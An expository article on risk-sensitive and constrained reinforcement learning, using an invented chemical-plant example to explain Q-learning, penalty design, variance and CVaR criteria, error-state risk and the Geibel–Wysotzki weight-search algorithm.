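# Risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning, and its relation to Pareto-front approximation

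## Learning from reward when some outcomes must be avoided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. In the standard version, the agent's only aim is to get as much reward as possible on average. Many real tasks have more than one aim. A delivery robot should be quick and should also avoid running into people, and a data centre should save power without letting its machines overheat. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning handles such tasks by changing how the agent's results are measured, so that bad outcomes count for more. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward as it is and adds limits that the agent must respect. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, a related field, looks for the Pareto front, which is the full set of best available trade-offs between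 the aims, or for an approximation to it. The three fields often work on essentially the same problem, and much of the interest lies in how to convert an answer from one field's terms into another's.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) explains its goal with the example of a chemical plant, which we also use below. The agent controls the plant. Running the reaction hotter gives more product, but running it too hot can blow up the plant with people inside. The yield is the reward and the explosion is the danger. The plant's numbers below are made up.

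### States, policies and value

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the plant's temperature and pressure, say), a set of actions (heat gently, heat strongly, cool), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine those probabilities, regardless of how the plant reached that state. If each hour at high temperature weakens a weld, the state must also include the weld's wear for this to hold.

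A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a randomised one draws its action by chance, for instance choosing strong heating with probability 0.3. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also use anything that happened earlier, as in "heat strongly unless the pressure alarm has gone off twice today". Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that history-dependence and randomisation both have practical drawbacks. Storing a history takes memory, and a randomised decision depends partly on a random-number generator, which can be hard to explain to practitioners in a field such as healthcare.

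The return is the sum of the rewards in one run. When runs are long or endless, researchers usually discount it, which means that they multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a steady 10 tonnes an hour for ever gives a return of 100, and a tonne that arrives ten hours from now counts for about a third of a tonne today. A factor closer to 1 makes the controller give more weight to later rewards, but it also slows most algorithms.

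Even under a fixed policy, the return varies by chance from one run to the next. The value V of a policy is its average return, so a policy that returns 100 every time has the same value as one that returns 200 half the time and nothing otherwise.

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return, some stationary deterministic policy is at least as good, from every starting state, as any other policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones. The future depends on the past only through the current state, so remembering more does not help. Choosing randomly among actions earns the average of what those actions earn, which cannot exceed the best of them. Both parts of this argument assume that there is only one quantity to maximise, and a limit on a second quantity can invalidate it.

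### One step of Q-learning

The controller does not know the plant's probabilities. Q-learning is a classic way to learn a good policy without them and without building a model of the plant. It uses a table of Q-values. The Q-value of a state and an action, Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Once the controller has the Q-values for the best policy, it can act well by looking up the current state and taking the action with the largest entry.

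Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe the learning as a sequence of small corrections. In state s the controller takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It now has a fresh estimate of what the action was worth, namely the reward it just received plus γ times the best Q-value on offer in s′. It moves the old entry a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards this fresh estimate:

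Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions b. Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the table has 50 for strong heating in the state "hot". The controller heats strongly, gets 8 tonnes, and arrives in a state whose best entry is 60. The fresh estimate is 8 + 0.9 × 60 = 62. The old entry was 12 too low, so it goes up by a tenth of that, to 51.2. All other entries stay as they were.

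The early entries are mostly wrong because each correction uses other entries that are also guesses. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table still converges to the right values with probability 1 if four conditions hold. The rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each state-action pair must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The Q-values must be stored in an explicit table with one entry per pair. Finally, the controller must try every action in every state infinitely often.

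The theorem's last condition requires the controller to keep trying strong heating even in states where it causes explosions. This is slow in a simulator but unacceptable in a real plant, so a method that finds a safe policy may be unsafe to use while it is learning.

### The obvious idea, and two complaints about it

The obvious way to keep the controller from blowing up the plant is to give it a large negative reward when it does, which requires no other changes. If the next hour of strong heating in the example above ends in an explosion, with a reward of −1000 and nothing to earn afterwards, the same update lowers the entry from 51.2 to about −54, and the controller will try other actions for a while. As the learning rate shrinks, the entry averages over good hours and explosions and settles at the true expected value of strong heating. A larger penalty makes the controller more cautious,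 so it seems that the designer only has to choose one that is large enough.

Geibel and Wysotzki have two complaints about this. The first is that the designer does not know what probability of disaster will come out.

A simplified plant, in which each batch is a separate run, shows the problem. Gentle heating is safe and yields 6 tonnes. Strong heating yields 10 tonnes, but with some small probability p the plant explodes and the reward is −1000. Strong heating therefore earns 10(1 − p) − 1000p on average, which is more than 6 when p is below 4/1010, or about 1 in 250. With the same reward of −1000 for an explosion, the trained controller heats gently and causes no explosions if p is 1 in 200, but heats strongly and blows up the plant about once in every 300 batches if p is 1 in 300. The designer can do this calculation by hand for two actions if p is known, but not for a plant with thousands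 of states whose probabilities the controller has yet to learn.

Even the size of the penalty depends on the units of reward and the discount factor. If someone starts recording the yield in kilograms and forgets to adjust the −1000, the penalty for an explosion cancels the reward for only one tonne of product. With γ = 0.9, an explosion fifty hours away counts for about −5 in the current decision, which is equivalent to half an hour's output at 10 tonnes an hour. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a penalty's coefficient has no meaning by itself, because it only weighs one quantity against others that may have different units, and that its effect on the outcome is often nonlinear and so hard to predict. With several dangers, the designer has to choose several coefficients jointly.

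Making the penalty infinite does not solve the problem, because it violates the condition that rewards be bounded. Also, if every way of running the plant carries even a tiny chance of explosion, every policy scores minus infinity, and the controller cannot use the scores to choose between them.

Even competent people can choose these numbers badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues then calculated, for each of the nine, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. This is the 1-in-250 calculation again, with kilometres per collision in place of batches.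 Even the strictest reward function scored driving as high as staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but this hardly affects the overall result. The designers presumably did not want such cars, but their reward functions implied a tolerated crash rate that they had never stated.

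Knox and colleagues discuss a reply to this. An untrained agent drives badly, so a realistic crash penalty may teach it never to move, whereas a lenient one lets it gather experience. In response, they suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either may well work, but someone still has to know the true value.

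One can train the controller, count the explosions in a simulator, change the penalty and train again, and people do work roughly like this. All eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until they were satisfied with the learned behaviour. If the explosion count is accurate, this method largely answers the first complaint, but it requires many training runs.

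Even a perfect chart of which penalty leads to which probability of explosion would not answer the second complaint, that valuing human lives in units of yield seems wrong. The controller would still rely on a figure for how many tonnes of product make up for a deadly accident. Not everyone shares this objection. Knox and colleagues propose a financial currency as the unit of reward for driving, which at least lets others see and dispute the price put on lives. The disagreement is moral, so experiments with a controller will not settle it.

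### A second signal

The alternative is to measure danger separately from reward. At each step the controller receives two numbers, a reward and a cost. The cost might be the litres of coolant used, the minutes spent above a certain temperature, or 1 when the plant explodes and 0 otherwise. A policy then has two averages, its value and its expected total cost, each in its own unit.

Reward and cost can also be discounted differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) discounts the reward but not the cost, so a disaster next month counts as much as one today. If the cost is 1 for an explosion that ends the run and 0 for everything else, the undiscounted total is 1 or 0, and its average is the probability that the plant ever explodes.

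What gets lost is the ranking. With one number per policy, any two policies are either equally good or one of them is better. With two numbers there may be no answer. Take four policies for the plant, each with its value in tonnes per run and its cost in explosions per thousand runs:

- Cautious: (50, 0)
- Moderate: (80, 2)
- Erratic: (70, 5)
- Aggressive: (100, 20)

Moderate yields more than Erratic and explodes less often, so nobody who cares only about yield and explosions has a reason to choose Erratic. This relation is called Pareto dominance. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which one result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. (For a cost, better means lower.) A result is dominated if even one other result dominates it, so Erratic is dominated even though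 it beats Cautious on yield and Aggressive on safety.

None of the other three dominates another. Moderate yields 30 more tonnes than Cautious but causes two explosions per thousand runs, and Aggressive yields 20 more tonnes than Moderate but causes another eighteen explosions. Whether the second trade-off is appalling depends on how one values tonnes against explosions, and dominance does not depend on those values. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of (50, 0), (80, 2) and (100, 20).

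The front depends on which policies one allows, so Grand-Clément defines it relative to a class of policies, such as the stationary ones. If the operator may toss a fair coin before each run to choose between Cautious and Moderate, the average result is 65 tonnes and one explosion per thousand runs. None of the four listed policies achieves or dominates this result.

A Pareto front can leave several policies to choose from, but the plant can run only one at a time. Researchers have dealt with this in four main ways. Some still give each policy a single score, but one that reflects the spread of the return or its worst outcomes as well as its average; García and Fernández (2015) list several criteria of this kind. Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ever reaching an error state, such as the explosion, and look for good policies that keep this probability below a stated limit.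 Work on constrained MDPs treats safety as a limit on the expected total of some cost, and the agent maximises value within that limit. Multi-objective reinforcement learning leaves the choice until the agent has learned as much of the front as it can and a person can see what each trade-off would involve.

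## The view that risk is the spread or the bad tail of the return

Suppose that one way of running the plant yields 9 tonnes every time, while another yields 20 tonnes or nothing with equal chance. The second averages 10 tonnes, so an agent that maximises expected value will choose it. An operator who owes a customer 9 tonnes would do better with the first. The first researchers to study risk in MDPs started from cases like this and looked for a better criterion than the average. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) warned that expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion, and complained that most researchers in the field had ignored the alternatives already available in decision theory.

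### Scoring a risky return

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised a certain equivalent, which is the sure amount that a decision-maker would accept in exchange for an uncertain return R. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, which leads to an exponential utility and this score:

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

Here E is the average over runs. When β is negative, exp(βR) grows quickly as R falls, so the bad runs dominate the average; the logarithm and the division then turn the result back into tonnes. A positive β does the opposite and favours gambles. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm for small β gives

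U = E[R] + (β/2) · Var[R] + smaller terms

so a slightly negative β subtracts a little of the variance from the mean. For the gamble above, whose variance is 100, β = −0.01 gives 9.5 tonnes by either formula. With β = −0.1 the approximation gives 5 and the exact score is 5.66. As β becomes more and more negative, U approaches the worst outcome.

One can also subtract the variance directly and maximise E[R] − k · Var[R], an idea from the portfolio theory of the 1950s. This is easy to understand, but it penalises returns above the mean as well as those below it. A policy that yields 9 or 30 tonnes with equal chance never does worse than the sure 9 tonnes, yet with k = 0.1 it scores only 19.5 − 11.0 = 8.5, so the agent rejects it. An agent that maximises exponential utility never makes this mistake. With the matching β of −0.2, the uncertain policy scores 12.4.

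Heger proposed maximising the worst possible return. This criterion ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-billion accident counts as much as a daily one. His α-value is less strict because it leaves out bad outcomes whose probability is less than α. A similar modern measure is the quantile, known in finance as value at risk, which *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) recommends because it guarantees a minimum gain with a stated probability. Neither the α-value nor the quantile depends on how bad the omitted outcomes are. If strong heating yields 10 tonnes but blows up the plant once in 300 batches, its α-value for α = 0.01 is 10 tonnes, whatever reward the designer assigns to an explosion.

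Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the bad tail. CVaR at level α is the mean return in the worst fraction α of runs. In the same plant, explosions make up a third of the worst hundredth of batches, so with a reward of −1000 for each explosion the CVaR at α = 0.01 is about −327. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks to 0 it becomes the worst case. An equivalent formula is useful for learning:

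CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − R)₊] }

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. One sets a target η and subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below it, then chooses the target that gives the highest result.

The table applies each score to the gamble between 20 tonnes and nothing. The sure return scores 9 on all of them.

| Score | Gamble | The sure 9 wins when |
|---|---|---|
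| Mean | 10 | never |
| Mean minus k × variance, k = 0.05 | 5 | k is above 0.01 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | 5.66 | β is below about −0.02 |
| Worst case | 0 | always |
| α-value, α = 0.1 | 0 | α is at most 0.5 |
| CVaR over the worst half | 0 | the fraction is below 10/11 |

Researchers still use most of these measures. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists variance, value at risk, CVaR and the entropic risk measure (another name for the exponential score) among the common choices.

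CVaR and exponential utility can also be read as ordinary averages under pessimistic probabilities. CVaR is the lowest average that can be reached when the probability of any outcome may be multiplied by up to 1/α. For exponential utility, the probabilities may change freely, but a penalty is added to the average, and the value is the lowest total. The penalty is 1/|β| per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With β = −0.1, the lowest total comes from raising the chance of getting nothing from 50% to 88%. The average falls to 2.4 tonnes and the penalty adds 3.3, which gives the 5.66 in the table, up to rounding.

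An agent that plans against such an opponent has some protection if its model of the system it controls is wrong. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) trained controllers to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinarily trained controller performed much worse when the length changed, while controllers trained with the exponential criterion were more robust.

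### Learning without the plain average

Q-learning works because the average return from a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted average return from the state after it. Each of the other criteria needs a substitute for this relation.

With exponential utility, the agent can multiply where it would otherwise add, because the exponential of a sum is a product: exp(β(r₀ + r₁ + …)) = exp(βr₀) · exp(βr₁) · …. Rewards it has already earned become a constant factor that cannot change which action is best. Howard and Matheson used this property to compute policies for a known model. With discounting, a reward t steps ahead enters the exponent with the factor βγ^t. If γ = 0.9, the agent's aversion to risk falls to about a tenth of its initial strength after 22 steps, so the best action in a state can depend on the time step. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov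 Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies exist under this criterion but need not be stationary.

The variance has no such relation. Whether another 5 tonnes will widen or narrow the spread depends on how the run has gone so far, which the current state may not record. The worst case, by contrast, is simple. Heger's version of Q-learning replaces the average over next states with the worst next state that has any chance of occurring:

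Q(s, a) = r + γ · min over possible s′ of [ max Q(s′, b) ]

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found this too pessimistic to be useful, since an investment manager who followed it would never invest. They also objected that exponential utility had no learning rule that worked without a model, though later researchers, including Noorani and colleagues, supplied some. Neuneier and Mihatsch's method leaves the return unchanged and rescales the surprises during learning. In ordinary Q-learning, the surprise is the new estimate minus the old entry. Their method multiplies positive surprises by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the entry was 12 too low and rose by 1.2. With κ = 0.5 it rises by only 0.6, whereas a surprise of −12 lowers it by 1.8.

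If the agent repeats the gamble between 20 and 0 many times, the gamble's Q-value settles at 10(1 − κ), where the weighted surprises balance. The agent therefore prefers the sure 9 once κ exceeds 0.1. Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that a table of Q-values converges with probability 1 for any κ strictly between −1 and 1, under the usual conditions, though more slowly near either end. As κ approaches 1, the policy approaches the worst-case policy.

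Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the method on an artificial share whose price drifted upwards between 1 and 2 and became more likely to crash the higher it rose. At each step the agent could hold the share or cash, and switching cost money. With κ = 0.3 the agent became more reluctant to buy but behaved as before if it already held shares. With κ = 0.9 it invested in only five situations, and under the worst-case criterion it never invested. They then simulated 10,000 runs from a state in which a crash was likely. Compared with κ = 0, the values 0.2 and 0.4 reduced the losses and left the distribution of gains almost unchanged, which a penalty on variance would not do.

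A given κ is hard to interpret, however, and Geibel and Wysotzki object that its effect on the value function cannot be written down explicitly. The difficulty arises because the method distorts each step separately. Suppose two independent tosses, each for 10 or 0, replace the single toss for 20 or 0, with no discounting. The average is still 10 and the variance halves, but the method scores both gambles at 10(1 − κ). A designer who cares about the total return would want the two tosses to score better.

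### Why CVaR depends on what the agent has earned

Applying CVaR at every step, known as nested CVaR, has the same problem. Over the worst half of outcomes, each toss for 10 or 0 is worth 0, so the two tosses together are worth 0. But the worst half of the actual two-toss runs is split equally between totals of 0 and 10, so its average, the static CVaR, is 5. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that nested criteria are easier to compute but harder to interpret, and often make the agent too cautious. They also cite a 2022 proof that learning the whole distribution of returns and then picking the action with the best CVaR at each step gives a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

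Static CVaR is harder because the best action can depend on the past. Suppose a first toss pays 6 or 0. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state and chooses between a sure 4 and a second toss that pays 10 or 0. The agent's goal is to maximize its average return over the worst half of runs.

- If it always takes the sure 4, the worst half averages 4.
- If it always gambles, the worst half averages 3.
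- If it gambles only after winning the 6, the worst half averages 4.
- If it gambles only after getting nothing, the worst half averages 5.

The last policy is the best, and no policy that uses only the current state, even a randomised one, gets above 4. The formula with the target η explains why a cautious agent gambles when it is behind. The best target here is 10, so after winning 6 the agent needs 4 more, which the sure option provides. After winning nothing it needs 10 more, and the sure option always leaves it 6 short, while the gamble leaves it 5 short on average.

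The agent therefore doesn't need its whole history, only how far it still is from the target. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding this one number to the state makes stationary policies optimal again. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's stock and use it for a broad class of criteria on the distribution of returns. They trained a single agent to play Pong that could aim for various specified scores, depending on its starting stock. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also adds a number to the state, and the agent subtracts each reward it receives from that number. Muni and colleagues call the number a budget.

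### Which step-by-step methods for CVaR are correct

The running total can take any value in a wide range, so the enlarged state space takes a lot of computation to search. From 2015 on, many researchers instead added the current risk level to the state, because this level always lies between 0 and 1. Their method relies on the theorem that, for a fixed policy, the CVaR today is a weighted combination of the CVaRs at the possible next states, each at its own risk level, with the weights chosen by an opponent. They let the agent pick the best action for each risk level and assumed that the resulting policy was optimal.

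Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this last step is wrong, no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. Suppose the example is changed so that the run ends if the first toss pays 6. If the toss pays nothing, the agent chooses between the sure 4 and the toss for 10 or 0, as before. The worst half of runs averages 4 if the agent takes the sure 4 and 3 if it gambles, so the right answer is 4. The risk-level method gives 4.33, which no policy achieves.

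The method is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the opponent has divided the worst half between the two results of the first toss. A real agent has to choose first. If it takes the sure 4, the opponent puts all the weight on the runs that won nothing on the first toss, for an average of 4. If it gambles, the opponent divides the weight equally, for an average of 3. At the division that produces 4.33, the method rates the two actions as equally good, so it may well return the gamble.

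Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, worked out exactly when the method misjudges a policy. They proved that its estimate is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. They also gave a counterexample to the idea that one policy, with the risk level as an input, could work for every starting risk level. In it, agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there.

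Methods that track accumulated reward do not have this flaw, as Hau and colleagues point out, but in Bäuerle and Ott's formulation the agent gets no feedback until the end of the run. Muni and colleagues showed that, for endless discounted runs, the only bounded solution of the update equation is a table of zeros, so a learner with bounded entries ends up with a useless table. They instead credit each step with the change it makes to the shortfall. This changes the total only by a known constant, gives feedback at every step, and makes the correct CVaR function the equation's only bounded solution. They proved that a form of Q-learning then converges with probability 1 on a grid of budgets. One training run covers all degrees of caution, because agents with different α start with different budgets. This does not contradict Godbout and Durand, whose result concerns policies that track the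 risk level.

A correct step-by-step method for static CVaR therefore exists, at least for problems small enough to solve with a table. Muni and colleagues tested theirs with 5,000 budget levels on a grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. As α fell, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters. Guarding against rarer disasters requires more closely spaced budget levels, because the bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/α. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound is 180 times the spacing.

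### Dangers that nobody listed, and dangers missing from the reward

The main advantage of this view is that nobody has to name the dangerous states in advance. In Neuneier and Mihatsch's share-trading experiment, the agent learned to avoid situations that led to a crash because a crash lowered the return, even though it was not marked as an error. The same would hold for a fault in the plant that no engineer had thought of, if it reduced the yield.

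None of these criteria measure a danger that does not reduce the yield. For example, a controller that produces 9 tonnes and then destroys the plant in every run has a return of 9, with no spread and no bad tail. Geibel and Wysotzki found that in a simple grid world, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal. In their later tank experiment, changing κ did not affect the danger.

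The designer can include the danger in the reward, as Muni and colleagues did with the craters. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) had to do the same in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, because Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, logs accidents without changing the reward. They gave each accident a fixed negative reward, then ranked complete runs by total reward and gave the poor ones more weight in training. This weighting reduced accidents and also raised the reward.

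A tail criterion makes the exact size of the penalty matter less. In the batch plant, with a 1-in-300 chance of explosion, an agent that maximises the average needs a penalty of about 1,190 tonnes before it prefers gentle heating, whereas one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.01 needs only a little more than 2. The designer still cannot directly set an acceptable probability of explosion, because that threshold follows from the penalty, the yields and α. With the penalty fixed at 1,000, the CVaR agent accepts strong heating whenever the chance of an explosion is below about 1 in 25,000, which is much safer than the earlier threshold of 1 in 250.

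## The view that risk is the chance of reaching an error state: Geibel and Wysotzki

The operator of the chemical plant may want a simple guarantee, for example that at most one run in 200 ends in an explosion. None of the criteria based on the return lets the operator set this limit directly. In 2001, Peter Geibel proposed measuring risk as the probability of disaster and letting the designer limit that probability, for MDPs with fatal states. He noted that researchers in the field had mostly used "risk" to mean the variance of the return. In 2005, he and Fritz Wysotzki developed the idea further in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which instead uses the term "error states" for states that are undesirable or dangerous to enter.

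### What counts as an error

The designer starts by marking some of the states as error states. A run ends when the agent enters one of them, but it can also end harmlessly in a goal state. The error risk of a policy from a state s is

ρ(s) = the probability that a run which starts in s and follows the policy ever enters an error state

The risk of a state s is 1 if s is an error state and 0 if s is a goal state. For any other state, the risk depends on the policy.

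Other researchers have applied this definition to different dangers. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses the term "error state" only for final states that involve damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. In *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs*, Taleghan and Dietterich (2018) give the example of a conservation manager who wants to control an invasive species as cheaply as possible while keeping the probability that a native species dies out below a limit.

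Error risk does not depend on the reward. The controller that produces 9 tonnes and then destroys the plant in every run, which scored perfectly on every measure of spread, has an error risk of 1. But somebody has to list the dangers. A fault that nobody marked does not count, however much yield it destroys. All marked states count equally, so a burst valve counts as much as an explosion unless the designer gives each its own limit.

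The probability covers the whole run, so it grows with the run's length. If the plant explodes with probability 1 in 1,000 each hour, the error risk is about 10% over 100 hours and 63% over 1,000 hours. If the plant runs forever, any constant chance of explosion above zero gives an error risk of 1, so a careful policy can have the same error risk as a careless one. The measure therefore works best for tasks that end.

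A run that never ends and never fails counts as safe, so a delivery robot that stands still forever has an error risk of 0. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter quantity, the probability that the agent reaches a designated set of states before it fails. The motionless robot never reaches them, so it gets the worst possible score, 0. In Geibel and Wysotzki's version, only the reward can make moving better than standing still.

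### Turning a probability into a return

With a cost of 1 for an explosion that ends the run, the undiscounted total already averaged to the probability of an explosion. To make this work for any set of error states, Geibel and Wysotzki add an extra state in which nothing more happens. From every error state and every goal state, the agent moves to the extra state on the next step and stays there. The step from an error state to the extra state costs 1, and all other steps cost 0. Since no run can leave the extra state, each run pays the cost at most once. Without discounting, its total cost is

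C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … = 1 if the run enters an error state, and 0 otherwise

Averaged over runs, this gives E[C] = ρ.

The agent incurs the cost when it leaves an error state, not when it enters one, because a run may begin in an error state. Such a run never enters the state but does leave it, so its total cost is 1, as the definition requires. With discounting, the average total would no longer equal the probability of reaching an error state. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 incurred after 20 steps would count as only 0.12.

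The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that strong heating in the state "hot" causes an explosion with probability 0.01, leads to "very hot" with probability 0.2, and otherwise leads to "warm". If the policy's error risk is 0.05 from "very hot" and 0 from "warm", the risk of strong heating is 0.01 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02. Unlike static CVaR, error risk requires no record of what the agent has earned so far.

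The agent can therefore learn risk in the same way as value, with a second table Q̄ next to the ordinary Q-table. After action a in state s, with cost c and next state s′, it makes the correction

Q̄(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q̄(s, a) + α · [ c + Q̄(s′, a*) ]

where a* is the action that the agent currently prefers in s′. It uses the same a* to update the ordinary table, so that both tables describe the same policy. If the entry for strong heating is 0.02 and α is 0.1, a step to "very hot" raises the entry to 0.023, while an explosion raises it to 0.118. A table that starts at zero stays at zero until the first explosion, so the agent has to experience errors in order to learn to avoid them.

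*RECREG* (2026) estimates a similar probability but uses a maximum instead of a sum. The entry for an action is the average of the larger of the present cost and the next state's entry. A run that enters unsafe states five times still counts as 1, so the run does not have to end at the first error. The estimate covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it stays informative in a plant that never stops.

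### Maximum value within the limit

With both quantities defined, the designer chooses a limit ω, and the agent's task is to

maximise V subject to ρ(s) ≤ ω for every state s from which a run may start

The four policies from earlier have values of 50, 80, 70 and 100 tonnes per run and error risks of 0, 0.002, 0.005 and 0.02. If the operator tolerates one explosion in 200 runs, ω is 0.005. Aggressive is then infeasible, and Moderate has the highest value of the other three. The operator does not have to compare tonnes with explosions, and would get the same answer if the yield were in kilograms.

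Whether a policy meets the limit can depend on which states the limit covers. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of reaching a state from which half of all runs fail. This adds 0.05 to the error risk at the start, so it may be acceptable under a limit of 0.13. But if the limit also covers the intermediate state, the policy breaks it, because the error risk there is 0.5. A limit may also be impossible to meet. If even the safest policy has an error risk of 0.01 from some starting state, no policy is feasible for ω = 0.005.

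The problem is a constrained MDP that, unusually, discounts the reward but not the cost. This mismatch causes most of the theoretical difficulties.

### Raising the weight on value

The algorithm combines the two tables with a weight ξ. In each state, the agent prefers the action with the highest

ξ · Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

At ξ = 0 only risk matters, and as ξ grows the agent cares more and more about value. The designer does not need to know the right weight, because the algorithm looks for it:

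1. Set ξ to 0 and learn both tables until the policy is stable. This gives a policy with the least risk, or close to it.
2. Compare its error risk with ω. If it is above the limit, the problem probably has no feasible policy.
3. Raise ξ by a small amount and continue learning from the existing tables.
4. Repeat until the error risk exceeds ω somewhere that it did not before, then go back to the last policy that respected the limit.

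In the 2001 version, Geibel counted the states whose risk was below the limit and raised the weight ξ until this number began to fall. If two actions had the same weighted score, the agent took the one with the higher value. Without a tie-breaking rule, an agent at ξ = 0 could not choose sensibly between two perfectly safe actions.

The four policies show how the search proceeds. The table gives ξV − ρ for three weights.

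| ξ | Cautious | Moderate | Erratic | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.002 | −0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.080 |

The agent begins with Cautious, switches to Moderate when ξ passes about 0.00007, and switches to Aggressive at 0.0009. Aggressive breaks the limit of 0.005, so the algorithm returns to Moderate. It never chooses Erratic, which Moderate dominates.

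If ξ is increased in steps that are too large, the algorithm can skip the best policy within the limit. With steps of 0.001, it would jump from Cautious to Aggressive, find that Aggressive breaks the limit, and return to Cautious, giving up 30 tonnes per run. The right step size also depends on the units of reward. If the yield is measured in kilograms instead of tonnes, each switch between policies happens at a thousandth of the weight. The units no longer determine how dangerous the final policy may be, as they do with a fixed penalty, but they still affect how small the steps must be.

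### How two discount factors can make learning oscillate

If reward and cost have the same discount factor, learning at a fixed ξ is ordinary Q-learning. At each step, the agent in effect receives a single reward equal to the original reward times ξ, minus the cost, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem applies under its usual conditions. If the discount factors differ, no single reward at each step reproduces the weighted score, and the agent may switch between policies forever.

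Suppose the plant is hot and the controller can either shut it down, which ends the run with no further yield or danger, or run it for another hour. An hour of running yields 1.9 tonnes on average. The hour ends in an explosion with probability 0.01 and with a finished batch with probability 0.09. Otherwise the plant is still hot and the controller faces the same choice. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always keeps running has a value of 10 tonnes and an error risk of 0.1.

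With ξ at 0.008, always running scores 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02 and shutting down scores 0, so the controller chooses to shut down. But once its tables reflect this choice, "run" means running for one hour and then shutting down, which scores 0.0152 − 0.01 = 0.0052. This is better than 0, so the controller goes back to running. Once the tables reflect that change, running scores −0.02 again.

This happens because discounting shrinks the yield of later hours but not their risk. Running for the next hour therefore looks worth the risk while running for a distant hour does not, yet each distant hour eventually becomes the next one. The best plan here is to run for four hours and then shut down, which scores about 0.011. No stationary policy can follow this plan, because the plant is in the same state after four hours as at the start.

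A learner can also oscillate without using a weighted sum. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that takes the highest-value action among those whose risk is within the limit. In their example, a failure state, two ordinary states and a goal lie in a row. Every step gives a reward of −1, so failing quickly earns a higher total reward than taking many steps. In the state next to failure, the agent can try to move left, towards failure, or right, and it moves as intended with probability 0.7. From the other ordinary state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the state next to failure.

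Always aiming left fails with probability 0.886, and always aiming right with probability 0.588. The limit on risk is 0.85. While the agent's policy is to aim right, a single move to the left has a risk of only 0.824, because this figure assumes the agent aims right afterwards. That is below the limit, and left has the higher value, so the agent switches to always aiming left. The risk of left then rises to 0.886, which exceeds the limit, so the agent switches back to aiming right and the cycle repeats.

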